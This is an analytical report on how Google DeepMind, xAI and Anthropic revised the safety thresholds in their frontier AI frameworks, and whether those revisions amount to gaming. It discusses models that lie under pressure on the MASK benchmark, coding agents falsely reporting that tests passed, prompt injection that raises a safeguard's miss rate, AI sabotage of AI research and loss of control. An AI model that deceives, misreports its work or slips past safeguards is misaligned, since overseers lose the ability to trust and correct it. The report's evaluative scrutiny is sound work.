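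The developer can truthfully say either that the harm will probably stay under the limit or that expected harm is twice the limit. Expected harm is the mean, so a limit on expected harm rules out this release. But if a framework refers only to "estimated harm", the developer can look at both the mean and the median and then choose the median.

The most likely value is much lower, at about $0.11 billion. According to research that Murray and colleagues cite, experts tend to report the most likely value when asked for their best guess, so averaging a panel's guesses would badly understate expected harm. Murray and colleagues avoid this by fitting a distribution to each expert's whole range.

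The width of the interval can also decide the result. If the developer keeps the median at $0.8 billion but narrows the interval to a factor of two each way, the mean falls to $0.87 billion and the model passes. New data can justify a narrower interval, but overconfident experts would produce the same change.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to add a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments and safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave this margin out. One way to include it is to require the top of the 90% interval to stay under the limit. In this example, the top is $8 billion with the wide interval and $1.6 billion with the narrow one, so the model would fail either way.

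### Whether explicit numbers expose revisions

Supporters of quantitative models can reply that all this is visible only because someone wrote the numbers down. A prediction that an AI model will "significantly" increase harm is very hard to prove wrong. But Murray and colleagues argue that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly figures show no change, that is strong evidence against the risk model and a reason to review its inputs. Explicit numbers also let experts find exactly where they disagree.

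This is a good argument for publishing the inputs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* prints two values for one success rate, so readers can see that they differ by a factor of seven. In the invented example, a reader with the old and new inputs would notice that 0.5 had become 0.45. If the framework had said only that the model must not provide "meaningful uplift", the company's staff could have become equally lenient without changing its wording.

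The argument is much weaker if the developer publishes only the result. JPMorgan had precise daily figures from both models, and its investors still couldn't tell that the method had changed. Ziosi and colleagues add that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision. A board that sees an estimate of $0.92 billion next to a limit of $1 billion may take the difference seriously, even though the experts disagree by many times that amount.

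Comparing a risk estimate with yearly damage also catches only large errors. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of global cybercrime damage with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1,000 billion. A tenfold rise should be obvious. Their $67.9 billion would be a rise of about 14% on the central figure, which investigators might detect by repeating the survey every year. An extra $1 billion would be a rise of 0.2%, which is far too small to detect. Yearly data could therefore show that a risk model is very wrong, but not whether a release near the limit should have passed.

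### Testing predictions of rare catastrophes

Banks can back-test a 95% VaR because losses should exceed it about a dozen times a year. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose a risk model puts the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe at 1% a year when the true chance is 5%. The chance of going ten years without one would still be 60%, compared with 90% if the model were right, so a decade without a catastrophe is only weak evidence for the lower figure. Even if the risk stayed constant, establishing with 95% confidence that the annual chance is below 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

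Safeguards make the record harder to interpret. If a developer withholds a model and no catastrophe follows, the risk estimate may have been too high, or withholding the model may have prevented one.

When Anterola and colleagues applied their formula to biological weapons, they divided an attack into six stages, from the initial idea to evading detection, but gave no numbers for attempts, success or casualties. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that nobody has observed any of the three. Breach reports can correct a bad estimate in cybersecurity, but a biological risk model "cannot be back-tested against outcomes that do not exist".

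Tests of AI models don't fill the gap, because they cover knowledge and planning much better than physical work. Anthropic's trials of how much a model helps people with laboratory protocols come closest to a full test. People scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it. The ratio was 1.97 with Claude Opus 4.5, just under the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance, and evaluators then judged the next model slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be noise.

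The structure of the biological model is also uncertain. An attacker may have several ways to acquire or spread an agent, and counting only one of them understates the chance of success. A team that completes one difficult stage is also more likely to complete the next. Anterola and colleagues were right not to calculate a total, because it would have been a product of guesses that no data could correct. But without a total, the assessment of one of the gravest risks in developers' frameworks still depends on qualitative judgement.

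Some inputs can be tested without waiting for a catastrophe, such as a prediction that half of all attackers get past a certain stage. If the true rate is 50%, 400 well-documented attempts would produce a success rate between 45% and 55% about 95 times in 100, so a few hundred cases are enough to start distinguishing 50% from 45%. Auditors can test a release factor by measuring how often false identities pass the developer's checks, how often users get round a model's refusals and how often criminals take over legitimate accounts. Anterola and colleagues also propose replacing their assumptions about attempts and damage with data from insurance claims and records of breaches and ransom payments. For biology, they would treat a sustained rise in the estimates for the practical stages, such as producing and spreading an agent, as a warning, although no agreed test of those stages exists yet.

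Records of attacks are poor, however. Attackers seldom publicise their failures, and companies can report only the attacks they notice and often don't disclose those. According to Ziosi and colleagues, public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports and don't share a common format. Murray and colleagues found too few reports for reliable statistics.

Even good records of ordinary attacks can miss the rare ones that do the most damage. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates total risk where a few extreme events cause much of the damage. In the invented example, each successful attack costs $5 million. If one success in 10,000 instead cost $50 billion, the average would double to $10 million. At about 312 successes a year, such an attack would happen once every 32 years on average, and until one did, the developer's records would support the $5 million figure.

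## Google DeepMind's rewording of its cyber threshold in 2025

In February 2025 Google DeepMind published a definition of its main cyber threshold based on the cost of carrying out an attack. In September it switched to expected harm, which is hard to estimate even to within a factor of ten. Two months later Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard hacking challenges Google had used on earlier models, and Google judged it to be below the new threshold.

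Google calls its capability thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". If a model reaches one of the misuse levels, Google has to write a safety case arguing that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough, and an internal body must accept it before release. A model that reaches none of the levels needs no safety case. Google also sets an alert threshold somewhat below each level as an early warning.

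### The old and new wording

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), a model reached "Cyber uplift level 1" if it could "significantly assist with high impact cyber attacks" and reduce their overall cost by "an order of magnitude or more". Under *Version 3.0* (2025), a model reaches that level if it gives "sufficient uplift" with such attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale".

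Both versions refer to "high impact" attacks. In February Google gave examples, such as stealing sensitive data from well-defended organisations or causing large-scale effects on critical national infrastructure, but it dropped them in September. It also changed "significantly assist" to "sufficient uplift", and uplift is now sufficient only if it leads to the stated harm. The definition therefore depends on the meaning of "severe scale", which Google doesn't define.

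The baseline also changed, which made the threshold stricter. The February version compared a model with the AI tools of 2024, and the September version compares it with a world without generative AI. Suppose an attack cost $1 million before generative AI and the tools of 2024 had already cut that to $500,000. A tenfold reduction from the 2024 baseline would mean a cost of $50,000, but $100,000 would be enough from the baseline without generative AI.

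Google also removed a second threshold, "Cyber autonomy level 1", which covered models that drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on organisations with limited security, for example by automating them. The one remaining cyber threshold covers high-impact attacks. Anterola and colleagues attributed most of the damage in their estimate to phishing and other common crime, so this removal may matter as much as the rewording. Google explained in a footnote why it removed an older category in February, but gave no reason for this removal in the September framework or the announcement.

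### Why the new wording needs a larger risk model

Tests can come fairly close to measuring the cost of an attack. A developer can compare how long specialists take with and without the model, or check which parts of an attack the model can do alone. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how Google studied at least ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and divided each into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attackers' final objective. One or two experts per attack estimated the cost of each stage, and Google estimated how much of the stage AI could foreseeably automate. This method is already a risk model, but it covers only the attackers' costs.

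To apply the September wording, Google also has to estimate how attackers will use the savings, which requires the rest of the expected-harm formula. Suppose attackers make ten attempts a year at a $1 million attack, one in ten succeeds, and each success causes $500 million of damage. A model then cuts the cost of an attempt to $100,000. Ignoring the baseline, the model has reached the February threshold whatever attackers do next, but whether it has reached the September threshold depends on how many more attempts they make. Five more a year would add $250 million of expected harm, and fifty more would add $2.5 billion. Even if that number were known, nobody outside Google knows which of these sums counts as "severe".

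In its published method for Gemini 3 Pro, Google still estimates only the reduction in cost. It didn't publish the size of that reduction or any estimate of added harm, so readers can't follow its reasoning from the tests to the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies include the estimated impact in their cyber threat scenarios, along with the attacker, techniques and stages of the attack.

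### What the Gemini models scored

Google's main cyber test is a "key skills" benchmark that it developed with an outside organisation. The first set, v1, has 50 challenges, 12 of them hard, and each tests a single difficult task, such as writing code to exploit a known vulnerability. The newer set, v2, simulates whole attacks with several stages. These version numbers are unrelated to those of the framework.

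The earlier scores come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Deep Think is a variant of Gemini 2.5 that explores several hypotheses in parallel.

| | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Framework in force | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
| Hard single-task challenges (v1) | 4 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Whole-attack challenges (v2) | No published score | 0 of 13 |
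| Hard challenges in a separate test of autonomous attacks | 3 of 13 | Test retired |
| Cyber alert threshold | Met | Met |
| Cyber uplift threshold | Not reached | Not reached |

Gemini 2.5 Pro met the alert threshold before Deep Think did. In the November report, Google gives 6 of 12 as the earlier score for "Gemini 2.5 models" without specifying which model.

Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 10 to 200 attempts. Gemini 3 Pro solved two of its 11 challenges through unintended shortcuts, and Google included them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly. Both choices make the score more likely to reveal a dangerous ability.

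Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was above the alert threshold but below the uplift threshold. It based the second judgement largely on the v2 result, which it called preliminary, and kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution.

### Whether Gemini 3 Pro crossed the old threshold

Watchorn and Frederiksen, two officers of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, argue that Gemini 3 Pro "may have reached" the February threshold. They point out that Google changed both the definition and the tests before releasing the model, and that even if it did so in good faith, outsiders can't tell a real safety improvement from a reclassification.

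Google's documents confirm that it changed the definition and introduced the new tests, but they don't show that the model crossed the old threshold. The February threshold was a tenfold reduction in cost, and Google never published an equivalent test score. A model can score highly on separate tasks and still reduce the cost of an attack by much less than that. For example, if a $1 million attack includes a $200,000 stage that the model can't help with, the cost would fall only fivefold, to $200,000, even if the model did everything else for free.

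The score of zero on whole attacks doesn't settle the question either, because a human attacker can do the stages the model can't. If that human work costs $50,000, a model that fails every whole-attack test still makes a $1 million attack 20 times cheaper. Google didn't report how many stages Gemini 3 Pro completed before it failed.

Watchorn and Frederiksen's claim is therefore possible but unproven. The missing evidence is an estimate of how much Gemini 3 Pro reduces the cost of an attack compared with the AI tools of 2024. Google was already using its tests to estimate cost reductions, so it could probably have produced this figure with little extra work.

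### The case for a threshold based on harm

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the September version in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, writing that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google added that its new method assesses expected real-world harm more directly than the old one, which had focused mainly on capability in isolation. Neither explanation is specific to the cyber threshold.

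In February, nine months before it released Gemini 3 Pro, Google acknowledged that it had chosen conservative thresholds and that it was unclear how far they corresponded to real harm. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, archived by AGORA, also lists "greater precision in risk modeling" among the aims for future versions.

There is a good argument for the change. A tenfold fall in cost may do little damage if the only groups interested in an attack could already afford it, or if defenders use the same AI tools. A smaller fall may do a lot of damage if it lets many more groups afford the attack. If a model enables an attack that nobody could previously carry out at any price, there is no earlier cost to compare against. A threshold based on harm can cover all of these cases, and in the last two it could be stricter than the old one.

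But Google could have gained most of this while keeping the old threshold. It could have followed Koessler and colleagues' compromise and used estimates of harm to justify the tenfold figure or replace it with a better one. Instead, it made the threshold itself depend on an uncertain estimate of harm.

### Correction or evasion

The reason for the new wording did not depend on one model's cyber score. Google also used the phrase "expected harm at severe scale" in its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which makes it less likely that the change was meant to accommodate a single result. The harder tests were justified independently too, because a benchmark can hardly measure further progress once a model solves 11 of its 12 challenges.

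The weapons results are more troubling than the cyber ones because a model with equal or better published scores received a lower rating after the definition changed. In August, Deep Think met the alert threshold for these weapons, and Google could not at first rule out that it had reached the full threshold, though later analysis convinced the company that it hadn't. In November, Google placed Gemini 3 Pro below even the alert threshold, although it did significantly better than Deep Think on one group of biology tests and about equally well on a test of virology troubleshooting. Google DeepMind described the updated framework as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The company also had evidence from expert red-teaming and preliminary results from a laboratory trial of earlier models, so the rewording may not account for the whole difference.

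The timing is suspicious but inconclusive. Google published the new wording on 22 September, seven weeks after the Deep Think results, when it knew its models were meeting the cyber alert threshold. It tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro during development but hasn't published the dates, so outsiders can't tell whether it had seen that model's cyber scores by the time it published the new wording.

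Google disclosed more than JPMorgan did. It reported Gemini 3 Pro's scores on both the old and new challenges, which was in effect a parallel run of its tests. But it did not say in the November report whether the model would have reached the February threshold. One sentence on this would have answered Watchorn and Frederiksen.

Google kept approval of updates inside the company, and Version 3.0 assigns their review to its corporate governance bodies. Outside testers examined Gemini 3 Pro and found that it still struggled with hard cyber tasks, but Google's experts decided whether the model had reached the threshold.

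Google also had less to gain from a lenient threshold than JPMorgan's traders did. Reaching the cyber level would have required a safety case, which Google itself would have judged, and a recommended level of security, which it had already adopted by August. Neither would necessarily have stopped the release. The public evidence doesn't establish that Google gamed the threshold by revision, but the new wording made gaming easier because it replaced a stated number with a judgement that outsiders can't check.

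### Changes since September 2025

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026) kept the wording of the cyber threshold. Google added a glossary but still did not define "severe". It raised the recommended security for models at this level from 2 to "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. Google also introduced Tracked Capability Levels for "significant but not severe" harm, but did not create one for cyber, so nothing has replaced the autonomy threshold it dropped in September 2025.

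Version 3.1 also adds the option of "updating the alert threshold" when a model sets off an alert, if Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the full threshold. This can be sensible, since an alert that every new model sets off no longer gives useful warning. But it also allows Google to change the alert threshold because a model has reached it. Google's list of changes mentions only "more detail" on risk management.

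Gemini 3.1 Pro, the next model in the series, had greater cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro and again reached the alert threshold but not the uplift threshold, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a record in an archive of company policies. In late July 2026, version 3.1 of the framework was still the latest on Google DeepMind's list.

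## xAI's honesty score and the models it was applied to

Google's September wording left outsiders to guess what "severe" meant. A numerical threshold on a public test would avoid this problem, because anyone could compare a model's score with the limit. xAI, Elon Musk's company and the developer of Grok, set such a threshold on 20 August 2025. Six days later it published a score far over the limit for a model that it released anyway.

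The *Risk Management Framework* (xAI, 2025) made deployment of a model conditional on "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". The limit addressed loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct an AI system or shut it down, because xAI reasoned that a tendency to deceive makes this more likely. The framework's February draft had applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it did not constrain any model xAI was about to release.

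### What MASK measures

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) is a public set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model reports its beliefs truthfully under pressure to lie. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI gives the model a reason to lie, records its answer, finds out in a separate conversation what it believes, and compares the two.

The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Suppose the model is instructed to act as press officer for a company that has recalled a toaster, and a reporter asks whether the toaster is safe. If the model says it is, but consistently calls it a fire hazard in neutral conversations, the reply counts as a lie. If the model declines to comment, or its answers in neutral conversations contradict each other, the reply doesn't count as a lie. A model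 can therefore lower its rate by refusing to answer as well as by telling the truth.

A limit of 50% is lenient, since a model could lie on 499 of the 1,000 questions and pass. Grok 4, xAI's leading model at the time, had a rate of 43%. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the same date as the framework, so when the company chose the limit, it probably knew that Grok 4 would pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical blog post, also objects that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning disasters caused by AI systems with aims their developers didn't intend.

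### The coding model

Grok Code Fast 1 is a model for writing software that works inside a program that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI acknowledged that this was higher than Grok 4's rate and suggested that safety training was partly responsible, because it taught the model to answer everything except clearly prohibited requests. xAI said the results "do not currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect the model to be "widely used as general-purpose assistant".

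The card never mentions the 50% limit. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes xAI's justification as a claim that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model. xAI's wording was vaguer and neither declared the model exempt nor admitted that the model had failed. Scope is one of the five things a developer can revise, and xAI in effect revised it for one model without changing the text.

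xAI's framework said that for some types of release the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". Gallagher therefore overstates the rule in saying that a model over the limit cannot be deployed. But to use this exception openly, xAI would have had to admit that the model was over the limit and explain which benefits justified releasing it, and the card does neither.

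Holding the model back would also have meant withdrawing it from people who already had it. xAI disclosed when announcing the model that it had quietly released it the week before under the codename "sonic", so developers were trying early versions at about the time the framework appeared.

### Whether coding falls outside the limit

There is a reasonable case for the exemption. xAI ran MASK on the model without the coding software around it, so the 71.9% describes a use xAI expected to be rare. Programmers also seldom ask a coding tool to mislead people. The model was weaker than Grok 4, solving 22.5% of the hacking puzzles in Cybench compared with Grok 4's 43%. According to xAI's framework, many loss-of-control scenarios assume a model with strong hacking skills, and a dishonest model without them may add little risk.

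Critics replied that the framework made no such exception. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the limit applied "full stop, not conditional on capabilities or use case". Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts as an agent. Unlike a chatbot, whose lies are only text until somebody acts on them, a coding agent changes files and runs commands, often with nobody checking each step, and then reports what it did. If it falsely reports that the tests passed, the programmer may install unsafe code.

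xAI later built a test for this kind of dishonesty. FalseClaimBench compares an agent's account of its work with the actual state of the files. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports a score of 84% for that model, where a higher score means fewer false claims, and 59% to 65% for leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The critics are right that a coding model's dishonesty matters, but nobody has shown that MASK measures the kind of dishonesty that matters in coding. A model might lie readily when told to play a press officer and still report its test results accurately. After the model scored 71.9%, the sensible next step was to test its honesty in coding work before releasing it.

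The best evidence against the exemption is xAI's own choice of tests. For the coding model, it dropped three of Grok 4's evaluations, those for political bias, persuasion and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), so it had already considered which tests a coding model could skip. It kept MASK, and said it ran the remaining tests because the model "can be used as a general-purpose chat model". It treated chat use as unimportant only when explaining the MASK result.

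xAI also had an early opportunity to write the exemption down. In December 2025 it replaced the document with a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, which it described as complying with a new California law. There xAI (2025) kept the honesty limit word for word and added no exception for coding models. A company that had concluded the limit was wrong for such models would probably have changed it then. The exemption therefore looks like gaming by revision, even if releasing a fairly weak coding model did little harm.

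The number did make the breach easy to see, since anyone could compare 71.9% with 50%.

### Which score counts

The framework also didn't specify which version of a model had to pass. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, an entry in its catalogue of AI models, gives a rate of 47% for Grok 4 Fast when it reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. Grok 4 Fast is a general-purpose model, so the argument about coding doesn't apply to the 63% figure. If the limit applied to each mode separately, the non-reasoning mode failed.

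xAI's other numerical limit has a similar gap. Its models must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The filter that screens such questions for Grok 4.1 missed 3% of the biology ones when users asked directly, but 20% when the questions came with a prompt injection, text designed to override the safeguards. The model might still have refused some of the questions that the filter missed. But the framework doesn't specify whether a developer should count questions asked under attack, and the answer could decide whether the model passes.

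### Just under the limit

In November 2025 xAI released Grok 4.1 in two versions. Grok 4.1 Thinking, which reasons before answering, had a dishonesty rate of 49%, and the other version had 46%. Gallagher calls the 49% an honesty rate, but the model card lists it as dishonesty. The 49% score is by itself weak evidence of evasion, though it is suspicious because it is one point under the limit and xAI had just released a model well over it.

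One reason is sampling error. With 1,000 questions and a rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points, so Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, could plausibly have a rate anywhere from 46% to 52% on a much larger set of similar questions. A model whose true rate was one point above or below the 50% limit would score on the wrong side of it about one time in four. A score of 49% or 51% therefore doesn't establish which side of the limit a model is really on.

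Sampling error also lets a developer choose a favorable score to report. Suppose a developer has five versions of a model, each with a true rate of 51%, and their scores vary independently by this much. The chance that at least one passes is 77%, so the developer can pass by reporting only the lowest score, without making any version more honest. Scores from repeated runs on the same 1,000 questions would vary less. A rule that fixes the version and the number of runs in advance would remove this choice.

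The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. xAI uses this prompt to tell its models not to deceive users, and it tested Grok 4.1 with the same prompt used in the public version. That is a fair way to test a consumer product, since users get the model and prompt together, but it means the score can change while the model stays the same. If a new sentence in the prompt turned 20 of the 1,000 answers from lies into truthful replies or refusals, a rate of 51% would fall to 49%. Microsoft's catalogue lists "honesty prompts" as a remedy for Grok 4 Fast's higher rate. xAI's card gives no score for Grok 4.1 without the prompt, so outsiders can't tell how much the prompt affected the score.

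Many scores would be more informative than one. Suppose researchers collected 20 scores within five points of the limit, from unrelated models. If the limit had no influence, roughly half should fall on each side, and 18 or more would fall below it only about once in 5,000 times. Such a cluster would show that the limit affected the scores, but not how. Developers might have picked favourable prompts or runs, or they might have trained their models to be honest enough to pass, which is the limit's intended effect. A second honesty test that developers hadn't aimed at would help distinguish these explanations, because real improvement should show up there as well.

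xAI's own scores are too few for this. Four of the six from 2025 lie between 43% and 49%, and none lies between 50% and 60%, but the models are closely related and two of the scores come from versions of the same model. The other two, 63% and 71.9%, are far over the limit, and a company that was quietly adjusting its results would hardly have published the higher one. xAI also wrote that honesty training had lowered Grok 4.1's rate, without giving the figure before training. If so, the model may have ended up just under the limit for a legitimate reason.

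### Later models and the current framework

By April 2026 xAI's scores were no longer close to the limit. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 27% on "a modified version" of MASK but doesn't describe the modifications. xAI thought the improvement over Grok 4 might come from better instruction-following. The 27% covers only one of the two modes that xAI released. In the other, several copies of the model work together, and xAI reported no score because MASK has to replace the system prompt, which interferes with each copy's instructions. The framework still required a MASK score for deployment and had no provision for a system that couldn't be tested with it.

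xAI removed the limit two months later. In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) no longer mentions MASK or the 1-in-20 limit on restricted questions. The new process is more thorough in some respects. It requires xAI to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, to allow a safety margin and to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. But the framework refers to "risk tiers" without defining them, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI gave no reason for dropping the numbers. Since its latest published score was well under 50%, it probably didn't drop the honesty limit to get a particular model released. It may have agreed with its critics that MASK was a poor measure of loss of control.

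On 8 July, xAI, now also known as SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 mainly as a tool for coding and other agentic work, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This time xAI reported an honesty score for such a model without dismissing it, but it had changed the grading. Under "MASK-Rectified", a reply doesn't count as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. Grok 4.5's lie rate was 0.67%, which xAI described as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

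| Model | Test | Reported dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | MASK | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | MASK | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | MASK | 47% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | MASK | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | MASK | 49% |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | MASK | 46% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | Modified MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% |

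There is a good argument for the new grading. xAI defines a lie as a knowingly false statement that the speaker intends others to believe, which excludes an actor reading a script. But MASK can create pressure to lie by giving the model a role, as in the toaster example, so a generous grader could excuse much of what the test is meant to catch. The drop from 27% to 0.67% reflects both the new grading and any real change in the model. xAI could have separated the two effects by grading Grok 4.5's answers under both rules, but its card reports only the new result.

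xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) appeared on 12 August, and five days later the company corrected several results in it, including the one for MASK. The corrected rate is 1.90%, almost three times Grok 4.5's. That is still very low, but under the current framework no particular score, high or low, would oblige xAI to hold a model back.

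## Anthropic's changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. For more than two years the policy committed the company not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards, even if that meant pausing. Between May 2025 and September 2026 Anthropic narrowed a security standard, changed how it judges whether AI is automating AI research, and withdrew the commitment to pause. Each change affected a different part of the release gate, so the case for calling each one an evasion is different.

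Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) pairs capability thresholds with AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards. Each level has a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards. A model needs ASL-3 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic can't show that a model is well below the threshold, it has to act as though the model had crossed it.

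If the ASL-3 safeguards aren't ready, Anthropic can use interim measures that give the same level of assurance. If it can't, it must withdraw the model or delete its weights. It must also pause training of equally capable models until the security standard is in place.

### The security standard before Claude Opus 4

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves that ASL-3 security has to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard.

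The standard covers criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excludes all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The new standard therefore does not cover an engineer with such access who wants to sell the weights, whom the previous version did not explicitly exclude.

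Anthropic gave a reason for each threshold that requires ASL-3 security. For weapons, the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thinks this is more likely through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets around a model's refusals, than through theft of the model's weights. It also says relatively few employees could steal the weights. For automated research, the main danger is that an AI system sabotages the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

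Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed both points within days. He argued that stolen weights could spread widely even if the thief had no interest in weapons, and that a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research. He also doubted that the excluded group was small, since Anthropic hadn't explained which systems "process model weights", and a large share of the technical staff might have access to those systems. If so, the change would also weaken protection against outsiders. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, and although Anthropic still has to keep them out, it no longer has to protect the weights from someone with that employee's access.

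Greenblatt mainly questioned why Anthropic changed the wording when it did. If its security already met the old wording, Anthropic had little need to revise the policy a week before a release. If not, it may have been violating its own policy from the moment it decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. He acknowledged several innocent explanations. Anthropic may have used temporary measures that met the old standard but were too expensive to keep, perhaps after a late review exposed a weakness. Or it may have decided about Opus 4 only after changing the policy, which would have left it about a week to decide before the release.

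Anthropic's changelog doesn't resolve this. In it, the company did not say how many employees the exclusion covers, what prompted it or whether its security had met the old wording. It also cited no new evidence, and its argument about jailbreaks would have been just as strong in March, when it published version 2.1.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy, made a shortfall look more plausible in February 2026, when he wrote that people had disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some believed that even technical employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which he thought was unrealistic in the time available. Others believed it did not require protection against sophisticated insiders, and he thought Anthropic probably met this lower standard. The May 2025 wording matches the lower standard. Karnofsky did not say that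 the company had ever broken its policy.

This revision weakened the safeguard required at the model's rating without changing the rating itself. Anthropic had a motive, since failing the old standard could have delayed a major release. The timing and the lack of new evidence make this the most suspicious of its changes. But outsiders cannot call it gaming by revision without knowing whether the security in place on 13 May would have met the old standard, and only Anthropic can disclose that.

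Anthropic had dropped another requirement seven weeks before the release. In 2023 it had promised that by the time it reached ASL-3 it would define ASL-4, including tests to warn that a model was getting close to the capabilities that would require it. Anthropic recorded the removal in its changelog for 31 March 2025, explaining that defining evaluations a level ahead would add unnecessary complexity. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported on release day that the current policy didn't publicly define ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", and Anthropic later pointed out that it had defined the capabilities that would require ASL-4, but the new policy didn't include the warning tests.

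The rating of Opus 4 is evidence against gaming. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the weapons threshold, but it applied ASL-3 as a precaution because it could no longer show that the model was safely below the threshold. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said its modelling suggested that someone might be able to use the model to synthesise a dangerous virus. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company looking only for the most lenient result could have used that uncertainty to justify a lower rating.

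### From task tests to a doubling of progress

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research, because capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can assess them. Version 2.2 of the policy divided this threshold into two levels. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic then needed ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case", a written argument that it had reduced the risk from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. A model reached AI R&D-5 if it could cause "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. This level required at least ASL-4 security, meaning protection against theft by states.

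At first Anthropic could rule out both levels with software engineering tests. If a model couldn't do a wide range of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, Anthropic considered it unable to replace a researcher. A model that passes may still be far from replacing a researcher, who also has to choose what to work on and notice when a result is wrong. Once models can do the tasks, the developer needs other evidence, so moving away from these tests was not suspicious in itself.

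Anthropic then relied more on its staff's judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that by the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the company was mostly deciding by whether its own arguments seemed reasonable. Karnofsky described an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the capabilities in the higher thresholds, because crossing one would have required a pause or slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, lists this incentive among the company's own reasons for rewriting the policy.

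Staff opinion is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up a whole company. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR, which reviewed the polls, considered them very weak evidence. Even if each estimate were right, the company would speed up much less. If AI made 30% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would take 72.5% of the original time, making the company about 1.4 times as fast.

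In version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold and kept one other. A model reaches the remaining threshold if it can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. Anthropic had already defined "dramatic acceleration" this way. In its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, it came to treat the test as a sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI.

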